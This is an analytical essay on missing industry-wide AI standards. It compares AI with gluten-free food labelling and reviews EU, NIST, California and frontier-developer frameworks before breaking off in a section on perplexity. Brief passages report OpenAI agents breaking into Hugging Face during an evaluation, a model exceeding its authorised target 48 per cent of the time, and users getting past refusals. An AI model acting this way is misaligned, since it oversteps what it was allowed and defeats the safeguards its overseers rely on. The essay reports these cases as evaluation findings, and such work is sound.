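# The lack of agreed industry-wide standards for AI safety and transparency, and the risk of a trust crisis

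## What a standard is and how the argument runs

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish accuracy scores, safety test results and descriptions of how they made their models. Critics object that there are no common, checkable rules for this, so each company decides for itself how accurate a system must be, which dangers to test for and what to tell outsiders. Many of these critics predict that one serious failure could make the public lose trust in the whole industry, and they want companies and governments to set standards before that happens. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026) that voluntary commitments by AI laboratories are a start, but that real safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

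People in this debate use the word "standard" for several different things, and the strength of the argument depends on which one they mean.

### Standards and their neighbours

A standard is a documented, shared specification of what a product, process or organisation must do or achieve, and someone can check whether it is met. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the narrower official definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under that definition, a standard is a document for "common and repeated use" that is established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The broader sense also includes specifications that spread without official approval.

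American manufacturers, for example, were printing "gluten-free" on food packets long before any regulation defined the term. In people with coeliac disease, eating gluten (a group of proteins in wheat, rye and barley) destroys the lining of the small intestine. In the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interview *Three Years Later, What is the Impact of the Gluten-Free Labeling Standard?*, the physician Alessio Fasano remembers the mother of a newly diagnosed child who spent three hours in a supermarket, found two things she could buy, and cried. The FDA defined the term in *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Foods* (2013). This rule bars certain ingredients and requires any unavoidable gluten to stay below 20 parts per million, or 20 milligrams per kilogram of food.

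That specification is a standard. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance with a "standard" is voluntary, while compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory. In practice, voluntary choices can carry legal consequences. American manufacturers don't have to claim that their bread is gluten-free, but if they do and the bread exceeds the gluten limit, it is legally misbranded. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. A company that uses a different method has to justify it in detail.

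Now suppose a bakery announces that it takes its coeliac customers seriously. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires. Customers can't check whether the bakery has kept it, but they could hold the bakery to a promise to stay under 20 parts per million of gluten, because that promise refers to a standard. The bakery may also have written instructions for cleaning its machines between the wheat loaves and the rice loaves. These are company policy. However good they are, they bind only the bakery, which can rewrite them whenever it likes. Some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have similar policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one.

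An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Like a laboratory test for gluten, it produces a number but doesn't set the acceptable limit. The number also depends on how the test is run. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

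### Procedures and results

A performance standard specifies the result a product must achieve, while a design standard specifies how to make it. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the manufacturer may use any material that passes. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes steel even if it would withstand the same pressure. Both NIST and the trade agreement prefer performance standards where possible, since they leave room for better products.

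Management system standards are further still from the product. They set out how an organisation should run itself, including who assigns responsibility, how staff record problems and how often managers review them. ISO 9001, for quality management, is the best known, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for AI. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points out that an organisation can comply with ISO's standards and still deploy a system that is biased or unsafe in a particular setting, because certification only assesses whether the organisation followed the right procedures.

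A serious regulator can have good reason to use process standards, and the gluten rule combines them with a measured limit. Fermentation breaks gluten into fragments that the usual laboratory tests do not reliably detect, so for foods such as yogurt and sauerkraut, testing the finished product proves little. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Gluten-Free Food Labeling Final Rule* explains that makers of these foods must instead keep records showing that the food was below the limit before fermentation and that they guarded against contamination afterwards. The agency relied on process where measurement was unreliable, but kept a measured limit at the last stage where tests still worked.

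Standards also differ in where they come from. A formal standard passes through a recognised body with its own rules. Under the trade agreement's code of practice, that body must normally give interested parties at least 60 days to comment on a draft. In the European system that Bisconti and Galisai describe, national standards bodies then vote on the text. Other standards arise because enough people use them. The QWERTY keyboard became standard because typists learned it and manufacturers kept building it, without a committee having to impose it. In between are private schemes, such as the certification programmes that hold gluten-free foods to 10 or even 5 parts per million. In *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), ISO concedes that private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but says their makers do not follow the disciplines of the formal process. ISO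 has an obvious interest in saying so, but the formal process does give outsiders a set procedure for objecting to a draft, which they usually lack when they object to a market habit.

### Who does the checking

A specification is of little use to a buyer until somebody checks it. The general name for this is conformity assessment, and NIST sorts it by who carries it out:

- In first-party assessment the supplier checks itself. A cereal company that tests its own oats and prints "gluten-free" on its own authority is doing this.
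- In second-party assessment the customer checks, as when the cereal company tests the oats that a farm delivers.
- In third-party assessment an independent body with no interest in the sale checks, and may issue a certificate.

Government has a separate role where there is a legal requirement. The FDA, for example, samples foods, inspects factories, reviews labels and follows up on complaints, but it does not require manufacturers to test for gluten.

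Carnahan and Phelps write that buyers and regulators generally rely on a supplier's own declaration where a faulty product would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can get the product off the market. The gluten-free label depends on penalties and recalls, since a mislabelled product can do significant harm to a person with coeliac disease. Third-party certification may give more confidence because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure. Buyers and regulators then have to trust the certifier, so many systems add accreditation, in which another body assesses whether the certifier is competent and impartial. Because products change, a certifier may also need to repeat its checks for a certificate to stay valid.

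Careful inspection cannot make up for a standard with the wrong scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, even a faultless inspection by a highly competent laboratory does not show that the pot is safe.

### A test with four parts

A workable test for an agreed industry standard is whether companies share the same definition of the property, way of measuring it, threshold, and way of checking.

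Before 2013, "gluten-free" failed at the first step. Food companies told the FDA that manufacturers had no universal understanding of the term and no uniform standard for producing such foods. Several wanted a standard because they thought competition would be fairer if everyone had to meet the same requirements. The FDA's 2013 rule then supplied all four parts, each of which took separate work.

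The *definition* settles which ingredients are allowed. Patients disagreed about oats, and the FDA allowed oats that stay under the limit. A food whose maker deliberately adds a pinch of wheat flour cannot carry the label, even if it tests below 20 parts per million.

For the *measure*, the FDA uses two laboratory methods in tandem, both of which several independent laboratories have evaluated.

The *threshold* was the hardest part. An FDA working group considered four ways to set one: use the lowest level that instruments can reliably detect, find a safe dose in human studies and add a margin, estimate the risk at each level of exposure, or borrow a figure from an existing law. The agency's outside advisers thought the full risk estimate would be the strongest approach, but the data for it did not exist. The FDA settled on 20 parts per million because no validated method could reliably detect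 less, and because some evidence suggested that most people with coeliac disease tolerate such traces. The threshold has been useful even though it reflects the limits of laboratory testing as much as medicine.

The *check* is the FDA's own monitoring. The FDA's *Gluten-Free Food Product Surveillance Sampling* reports that the agency tested 702 samples from more than 250 products in 2015 and 2016. Five samples broke the limit, all from one product, which the manufacturer recalled. BakeryandSnacks' *FDA survey shows excellent compliance for gluten-free labeled foods* reports that a separate FDA survey of 275 labelled foods found 98.9 per cent under the limit, and far more failures among foods without the label that people assume to be gluten-free. These figures show that the label is now reliable, but not how much of that is due to the rule, since neither survey has a baseline from before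 2013 and companies that choose to make the claim may be more careful to begin with.

The test also shows what is missing when an industry has only part of a standard. If companies all report the same benchmark, they share a measure, and perhaps a definition, but no threshold. Holding the same management certificate gives them all four parts, but only for their procedures.

### What standards for AI would have to specify

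An accuracy standard must first specify the task and the conditions, because a percentage alone means very little. A medical screening tool might catch 90 per cent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 90 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, it would flag 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. If 300 of the 1,000 were ill, the same tool would flag 270 ill people and 70 healthy ones, and about four alarms in five would be correct. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want a standard for clinical AI to state minimum sensitivity and specificity at defined rates of illness.

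The standard must also set the test data, the scoring and the margin of error. Many AI systems give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a standard must set how much variation is acceptable. The choice of statistical method matters too. In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and found that a more elaborate statistical model often estimated the uncertainty in the scores better than current techniques.

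No single accuracy threshold will suit every use. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool. They propose general standards for the methods and separate documents that set the thresholds for each sector. "Sharing a threshold" therefore means sharing it only for the same use.

A safety standard first has to list the hazards. Bisconti and Galisai's list runs from plain malfunction and bad data to harmful interactions with users and deliberate misuse. For each hazard, the standard then needs a test, a limit, a rule for what happens when a system exceeds that limit, and a rule for which later changes to the system require fresh testing. Where nobody knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that developers release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Test conditions matter even more for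 safety than for accuracy, above all for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that names three complications: how reliably the agent behaves, the software that surrounds the model, and the sealed-off test environment. The network left the detailed treatment of agents to other documents and did not cover attempts to break a system's safeguards.

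A transparency standard has to specify what information is disclosed, in what format and for whom. The engineering association IEEE has tried to do this for autonomous systems with its P7001 standard, which sets measurable levels of transparency for five groups of people, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Accident investigators, for example, get a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a requirement that *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) singles out. Some researchers doubt that one standard can work for everyone. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) argues that a single standard will probably serve the most powerful group, such as the people who build the systems, and give others the impression that the problem has been dealt with. This concern is a reason to state who each disclosure is for, but it hardly justifies letting every company choose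 its own format, which would leave readers unable to compare companies.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument for early standards runs as follows.

1. Agreed standards for the accuracy, safety and transparency of AI are missing.
2. Outsiders therefore cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones.
3. When one supplier fails, the failure damages trust in all of them.
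4. That loss of trust would do serious harm.
5. Setting standards early would prevent it better than waiting would.

People in the industry make some of these claims. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website that presents Anthropic's approach to disclosure, states that there are no widely recognised standards for transparency. It adds that overlapping reporting schemes collect similar information at different levels of detail, which makes companies hard to compare. These statements match premise 1 and much of premise 2, at least for transparency.

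The following sections test each premise separately, because any of them could fail while the others hold. A hospital without a standard might still find the careful supplier by running its own trial, which would make premise 2 false for hospitals. The public might blame only the company at fault, or might withdraw trust that the industry had never earned. The gluten-free example fits the first two premises closely but doesn't support the third. In the FDA's account, shoppers were anxious all along, and no scandal at one manufacturer stopped them from buying from the others. Premise 5 compares two courses of action, so someone could accept all the earlier premises, expect a crisis of trust, and still think that standards written too soon would measure the wrong things.

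## How far agreed AI standards are missing

The argument's first premise is that agreed standards for the accuracy, safety and transparency of AI are missing. Standards bodies, governments and companies have written dozens of documents on these subjects, and some now have legal force. Whether they amount to agreed standards depends on how much of the four-part test each one covers: a shared definition, measure, threshold and way of checking. Companies still set the threshold for themselves in nearly every case.

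### Two general guides

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, comes closest to being an agreed industry-wide standard, but it covers only a company's procedures. If a company that sells software for sorting job applications is certified, its customers still do not know how often the software rejects good applicants.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. There was no single definition of how an AI company should organise its own work, even though this subject had the most mature standard.

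The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that under the framework, organisations should specify why they are developing a system, what its particular features are, who has a stake in it and which settings matter. Separate profiles adapt the framework to sectors such as finance and healthcare. Two companies could follow all of this and still reach opposite decisions about the same product, because each decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

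Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk management standards for AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, deal with narrow systems rather than general-purpose ones. An early step in this kind of risk management is to define the intended use, which is easy enough for software that sorts job applications. The possible uses and misuses of a general-purpose model depend on what people type and which tools they connect, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

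### How the EU turns a duty into a requirement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Under the Act, such a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, among other things, but nobody can test software against the word "appropriate". Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and the Commission's FAQ sets out most of the route:

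1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, stating which legal requirements the standards should cover. For high-risk AI it asked for ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, human oversight, data quality and risk management.
2. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
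3. National members and other interested parties comment on each draft in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches the legal requirements to the clauses of the standard.

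After the fifth step, a company that follows the standard has the presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its compliance has to disprove it. The CV-sorting company would have a list of things to do and show instead of a vague duty. The route is slow, but it could in principle supply all four parts of the test and give them legal weight.

### Where the European standards stand

One standard has completed the process so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

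In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their approval process. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well at the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. It saves time but somewhat weakens consensus, since a standard may take effect before the committee addresses an expert's sound objection. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed.

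The completed standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says "This standard changes everything." That is a strong claim for a standard that supports one article of the Act, Article 17, and covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The CV-sorting company can now use an agreed standard to show that it manages quality, but it still has no harmonised standard for showing that its software is accurate enough.

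The drafts still to come may not supply thresholds either. In May 2026 the committee sent its risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), out for enquiry. According to the scope statement in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the same document, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves the levels to manufacturers, and standards for particular devices add numbers where possible. AI would need a similar second layer of standards. Until it exists, two companies could both follow the finished risk standard and accept very different rates of harm.

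### How much the missing standards delayed the law

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, moved sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI embedded in regulated products, such as surgical robots, moved a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first duties were due to start.

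Legislators gave missing standards as a main reason for postponing the rules. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council cite delays in producing standards and alternative guidance, and in creating national authorities to supervise the rules. They argue that together these delays would have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date. They do not say how much each delay contributed, and the Parliament's research service also calls the standards one of the reasons.

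The delay also had a political side. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it came amid talk of simplification and European competitiveness. Raposo thinks the real problem is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. The law is consistent with this reading, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the duties could have started without them. The missing standards probably made the delay much easier to defend.

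The legislators' reasoning is still good evidence for the first premise. They did not expect the text of the law to produce agreement on its own, and they wanted standards and guidance in place partly to reduce the risk that companies and authorities in different countries would interpret the same duties differently.

### What frontier developers have written for themselves

The EU is further behind on standards for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The European Parliament's research service reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for them. Most of what exists is the developers' own safety frameworks. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to publish one.

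Under these frameworks, a company must add safeguards or hold a model back when the model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Each company defines its own levels. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" gates and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, all of which serve as internal triggers. Nuclear operators, by contrast, share a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so they can understand one another's reports without first working out what the terms mean.

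*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these frameworks with risk management in older safety-critical industries. It uses 65 criteria based on practices in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks.

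The researchers then scored twelve companies' frameworks on every criterion. A framework got 0 per cent if it did not mention the practice, 25 for a partial treatment, 50 for a moderate one and 100 for an exemplary one, with a few scores in between. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

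Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Hardly any had a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on their list.

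Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' published frameworks, so the 18 per cent figure does not measure how safe the companies are. A company that writes little scores badly even if it is careful, and good writing can earn a careless company a higher score than it deserves. They checked whether each commitment was present but could not judge its quality. They also describe their benchmark as aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, by 21 per cent to 20, but AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5. Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

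Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion. That is three times the median and 20 percentage points above the leader. If all twelve frameworks had the same content, this score would equal the median, so the gap between the two is a rough sign of how much the companies differ. The gap also reflects some generous marking, because the calculation takes the highest of twelve scores on each of 65 criteria.

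The companies partly agree on which risks to monitor. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four areas, usually from the same list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most do not explain why they leave an area out, but Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature.

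Companies can also change their own thresholds. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Whatever its reasons, xAI needed nobody's consent to make the change. Some developers also measure their risk relative to competitors, and Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Over time, this could make companies' safeguards more alike by weakening all of them.

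### Rules that rest on the frameworks

Governments have begun to give these documents legal weight. In the EU, a developer of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice and send the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. Signatories' frameworks must therefore cover a common list of topics, and an official body reads them. The code is legally weaker than harmonised standards, though the Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool. The preamble to the Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect and no presumption of conformity, though companies may still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

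California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

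The idea behind the law, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, explains that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in methods that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies also hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and relies on them to publish the evidence. Public bodies have a role in verifying their claims, and what everyone learns is used to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

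This design makes a company's promises enforceable without deciding what they should be. The FDA can test a packet of biscuits against a limit that applies to every manufacturer, whereas California compares each company with the limit that the company chose. Two developers could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both obey the law. Detailed commitments also create legal exposure, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Companies therefore have an incentive to write "may" instead of "will", which gives the state less to enforce.

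Verification is limited as well. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Singer and colleagues view the law much more favorably, but they also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, and that the state still has to choose how detailed the frameworks should be. California could therefore get closer to a common standard by asking all developers for the same specifics. It already has part of a common standard for transparency, because every company the law covers has to publish something.

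### Too many standards, or too few

Anyone who has to comply with AI standards may feel that there are too many rather than too few. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on standards and quality, counts 18 published documents from the CEN-CENELEC committee alone and another 35 in development. The published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. Ziosi and colleagues also list other technical guidance, independent proposals and separate efforts in China, the EU and the United States, and warn of duplicated work and confusion about what applies where.

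The complaint is partly fair. A manufacturer of surgical robots has to comply with both the AI Act and the law on medical devices, and the Omnibus now requires the Commission to request standards that would let such companies meet both sets of rules together. More standards would help this manufacturer only if they replaced existing ones.

But many documents can exist without much agreement, and disagreement can even add to their number, since people who disagree tend to write separate texts. Of the committee's 18 published documents, only EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Standards also differ on basic terms. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and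 severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk very well under the first definition and still leave its customers exposed to harm.

Whether more standards would help depends on why agreement is missing. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems where scientists lack a consensus from those where organisations fail to act on one. The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI has both. A company that combined the industry's best practices would score 75 per cent on governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but the median company scores 20 per cent. Other industries worked out how to do this long ago, so a standard could mostly copy them. On analysing risk and setting limits, combining the best practices would score only 39 per cent. A committee could set a risk threshold now, but it would have little to base the number on.

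The first premise is therefore true for the accuracy and safety of AI systems, only partly true for transparency, and largely false for management procedures. The table applies the four-part test to each item.

| Item | Definition | Measure | Threshold | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Shared, for procedures | Shared, for procedures | Shared, for procedures | Independent certification |
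| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Shared in outline | Company's choice | Company's choice | None required |
| EN 18286 (EU, harmonised) | Shared, for procedures | Shared, for procedures | Shared, for procedures | Presumption of conformity, which authorities can rebut |
| EU draft on risk management | Shared, once final | Shared process, once final | Company's choice | None yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Shared criteria for frameworks | Partly shared | Largely the company's choice | AI Office receives the frameworks |
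| Developers' safety frameworks | Overlapping lists of risks | Company's choice | Company's choice | Mostly the company itself |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Shared duty to disclose | Company's choice | Company's choice | State enforces the company's own framework |

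## Why accuracy, safety and transparency claims cannot be compared

The argument's second premise is that buyers and citizens cannot use the scores and test reports that developers and independent groups publish to compare AI suppliers fairly. If they could, they might be able to tell careful suppliers from careless ones even without agreed standards. How true the premise is depends on whether the property being compared is accuracy, safety or transparency, and accuracy is the easiest to check.

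### Accuracy: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tests new models on it and publishes the results. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, but it needed a special test setup to do so, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

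The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what it retains between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write notes to keep information between requests. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions.

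ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 per cent at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With OpenAI's features, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent across the reasoning settings.

Both results are correct, and ARC Prize reports both because they serve different purposes. A customer still choosing between suppliers needs the lower score, while one who has already chosen OpenAI and will use its memory features may care more about the higher one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard harness. That is almost nine points ahead of OpenAI's score on the same harness, though it looks well behind OpenAI's higher score of 100 per cent.

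Of the four parts of the test, this example has a shared definition of success and a shared check, since ARC Prize does the testing. It lacks a shared measure because there are two versions, and a company can advertise the one that suits it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9 per cent score. The example also lacks a threshold, since nobody has worked out what score on puzzle games would make a model good enough for, say, processing insurance claims.

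In a second example, closer to everyday use, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 per cent of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate varied widely between chatbots. It was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 per cent.

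Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. That objection is fair in principle, since most voters use the website or app, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version, which weakens it considerably. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure for Copilot may already be out of date.

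This case also lacks an agreed measure, because the nonprofit and Anthropic disagree about which version of the product to test. There is no third party whose ruling both have agreed to accept, and no threshold for how many wrong answers about voting are too many. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot can't vote, which suggests that the limit should be well below 14 per cent.

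Shared measures of accuracy also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, let people compare models for years. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93, and that companies have stopped publishing their results. If an accuracy standard named a particular benchmark, someone would therefore have to replace that benchmark every few years.

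### Safety: what passing a test means

Developers test whether their models could help someone do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons in a technical report. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

Suppose two developers run this test and both find that 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it. The first developer has decided in advance that doubling the success rate is unacceptable, so its model fails. The second has set its limit at a rise of 25 percentage points, so its model passes. Both can truthfully publish that they tested for biological risk and followed their own safety framework. A reader who sees only "passed" and "failed" would conclude that the second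 model is safer.

In practice, developers' results would differ because they would choose different tasks and put different amounts of effort into them, for example by allowing more or fewer attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps in at least one of ten attempts. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A developer who tested the same model only once would most likely report that it could not complete the attack.

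Safety test results also depend on how hard the testers try to get past a model's refusals. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still have the knowledge needed to carry it out, and users will have months to find a way of asking that works. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, a commenter on the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from the company's documents that the UK institute had received only shallow access. The commenter noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. This is one person's reading of old documents, but "tested by an outside body" can indeed describe very different tests.

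Companies also invent their own tests, often for good reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. These results show a large improvement between two OpenAI models, but not whether Astra behaves better than a model from Google or Anthropic. The strength of a zero result also depends on the number of trials. Zero failures in 30 trials is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, whereas zero in 3,000 would put the rate below about 0.1 per cent.

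If one body ran the same test on several models, most of these differences would disappear, though each developer would still set its own threshold. The UK institute ran the network simulation on both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people can compare their results on that task directly.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two frontier developers argued in public about what a common measure should be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

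A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of *N* tokens, with *p* standing for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki's figures are for models that have learned from huge amounts of text in pretraining but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses equal perplexities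 of about 2.7 and 2.1.

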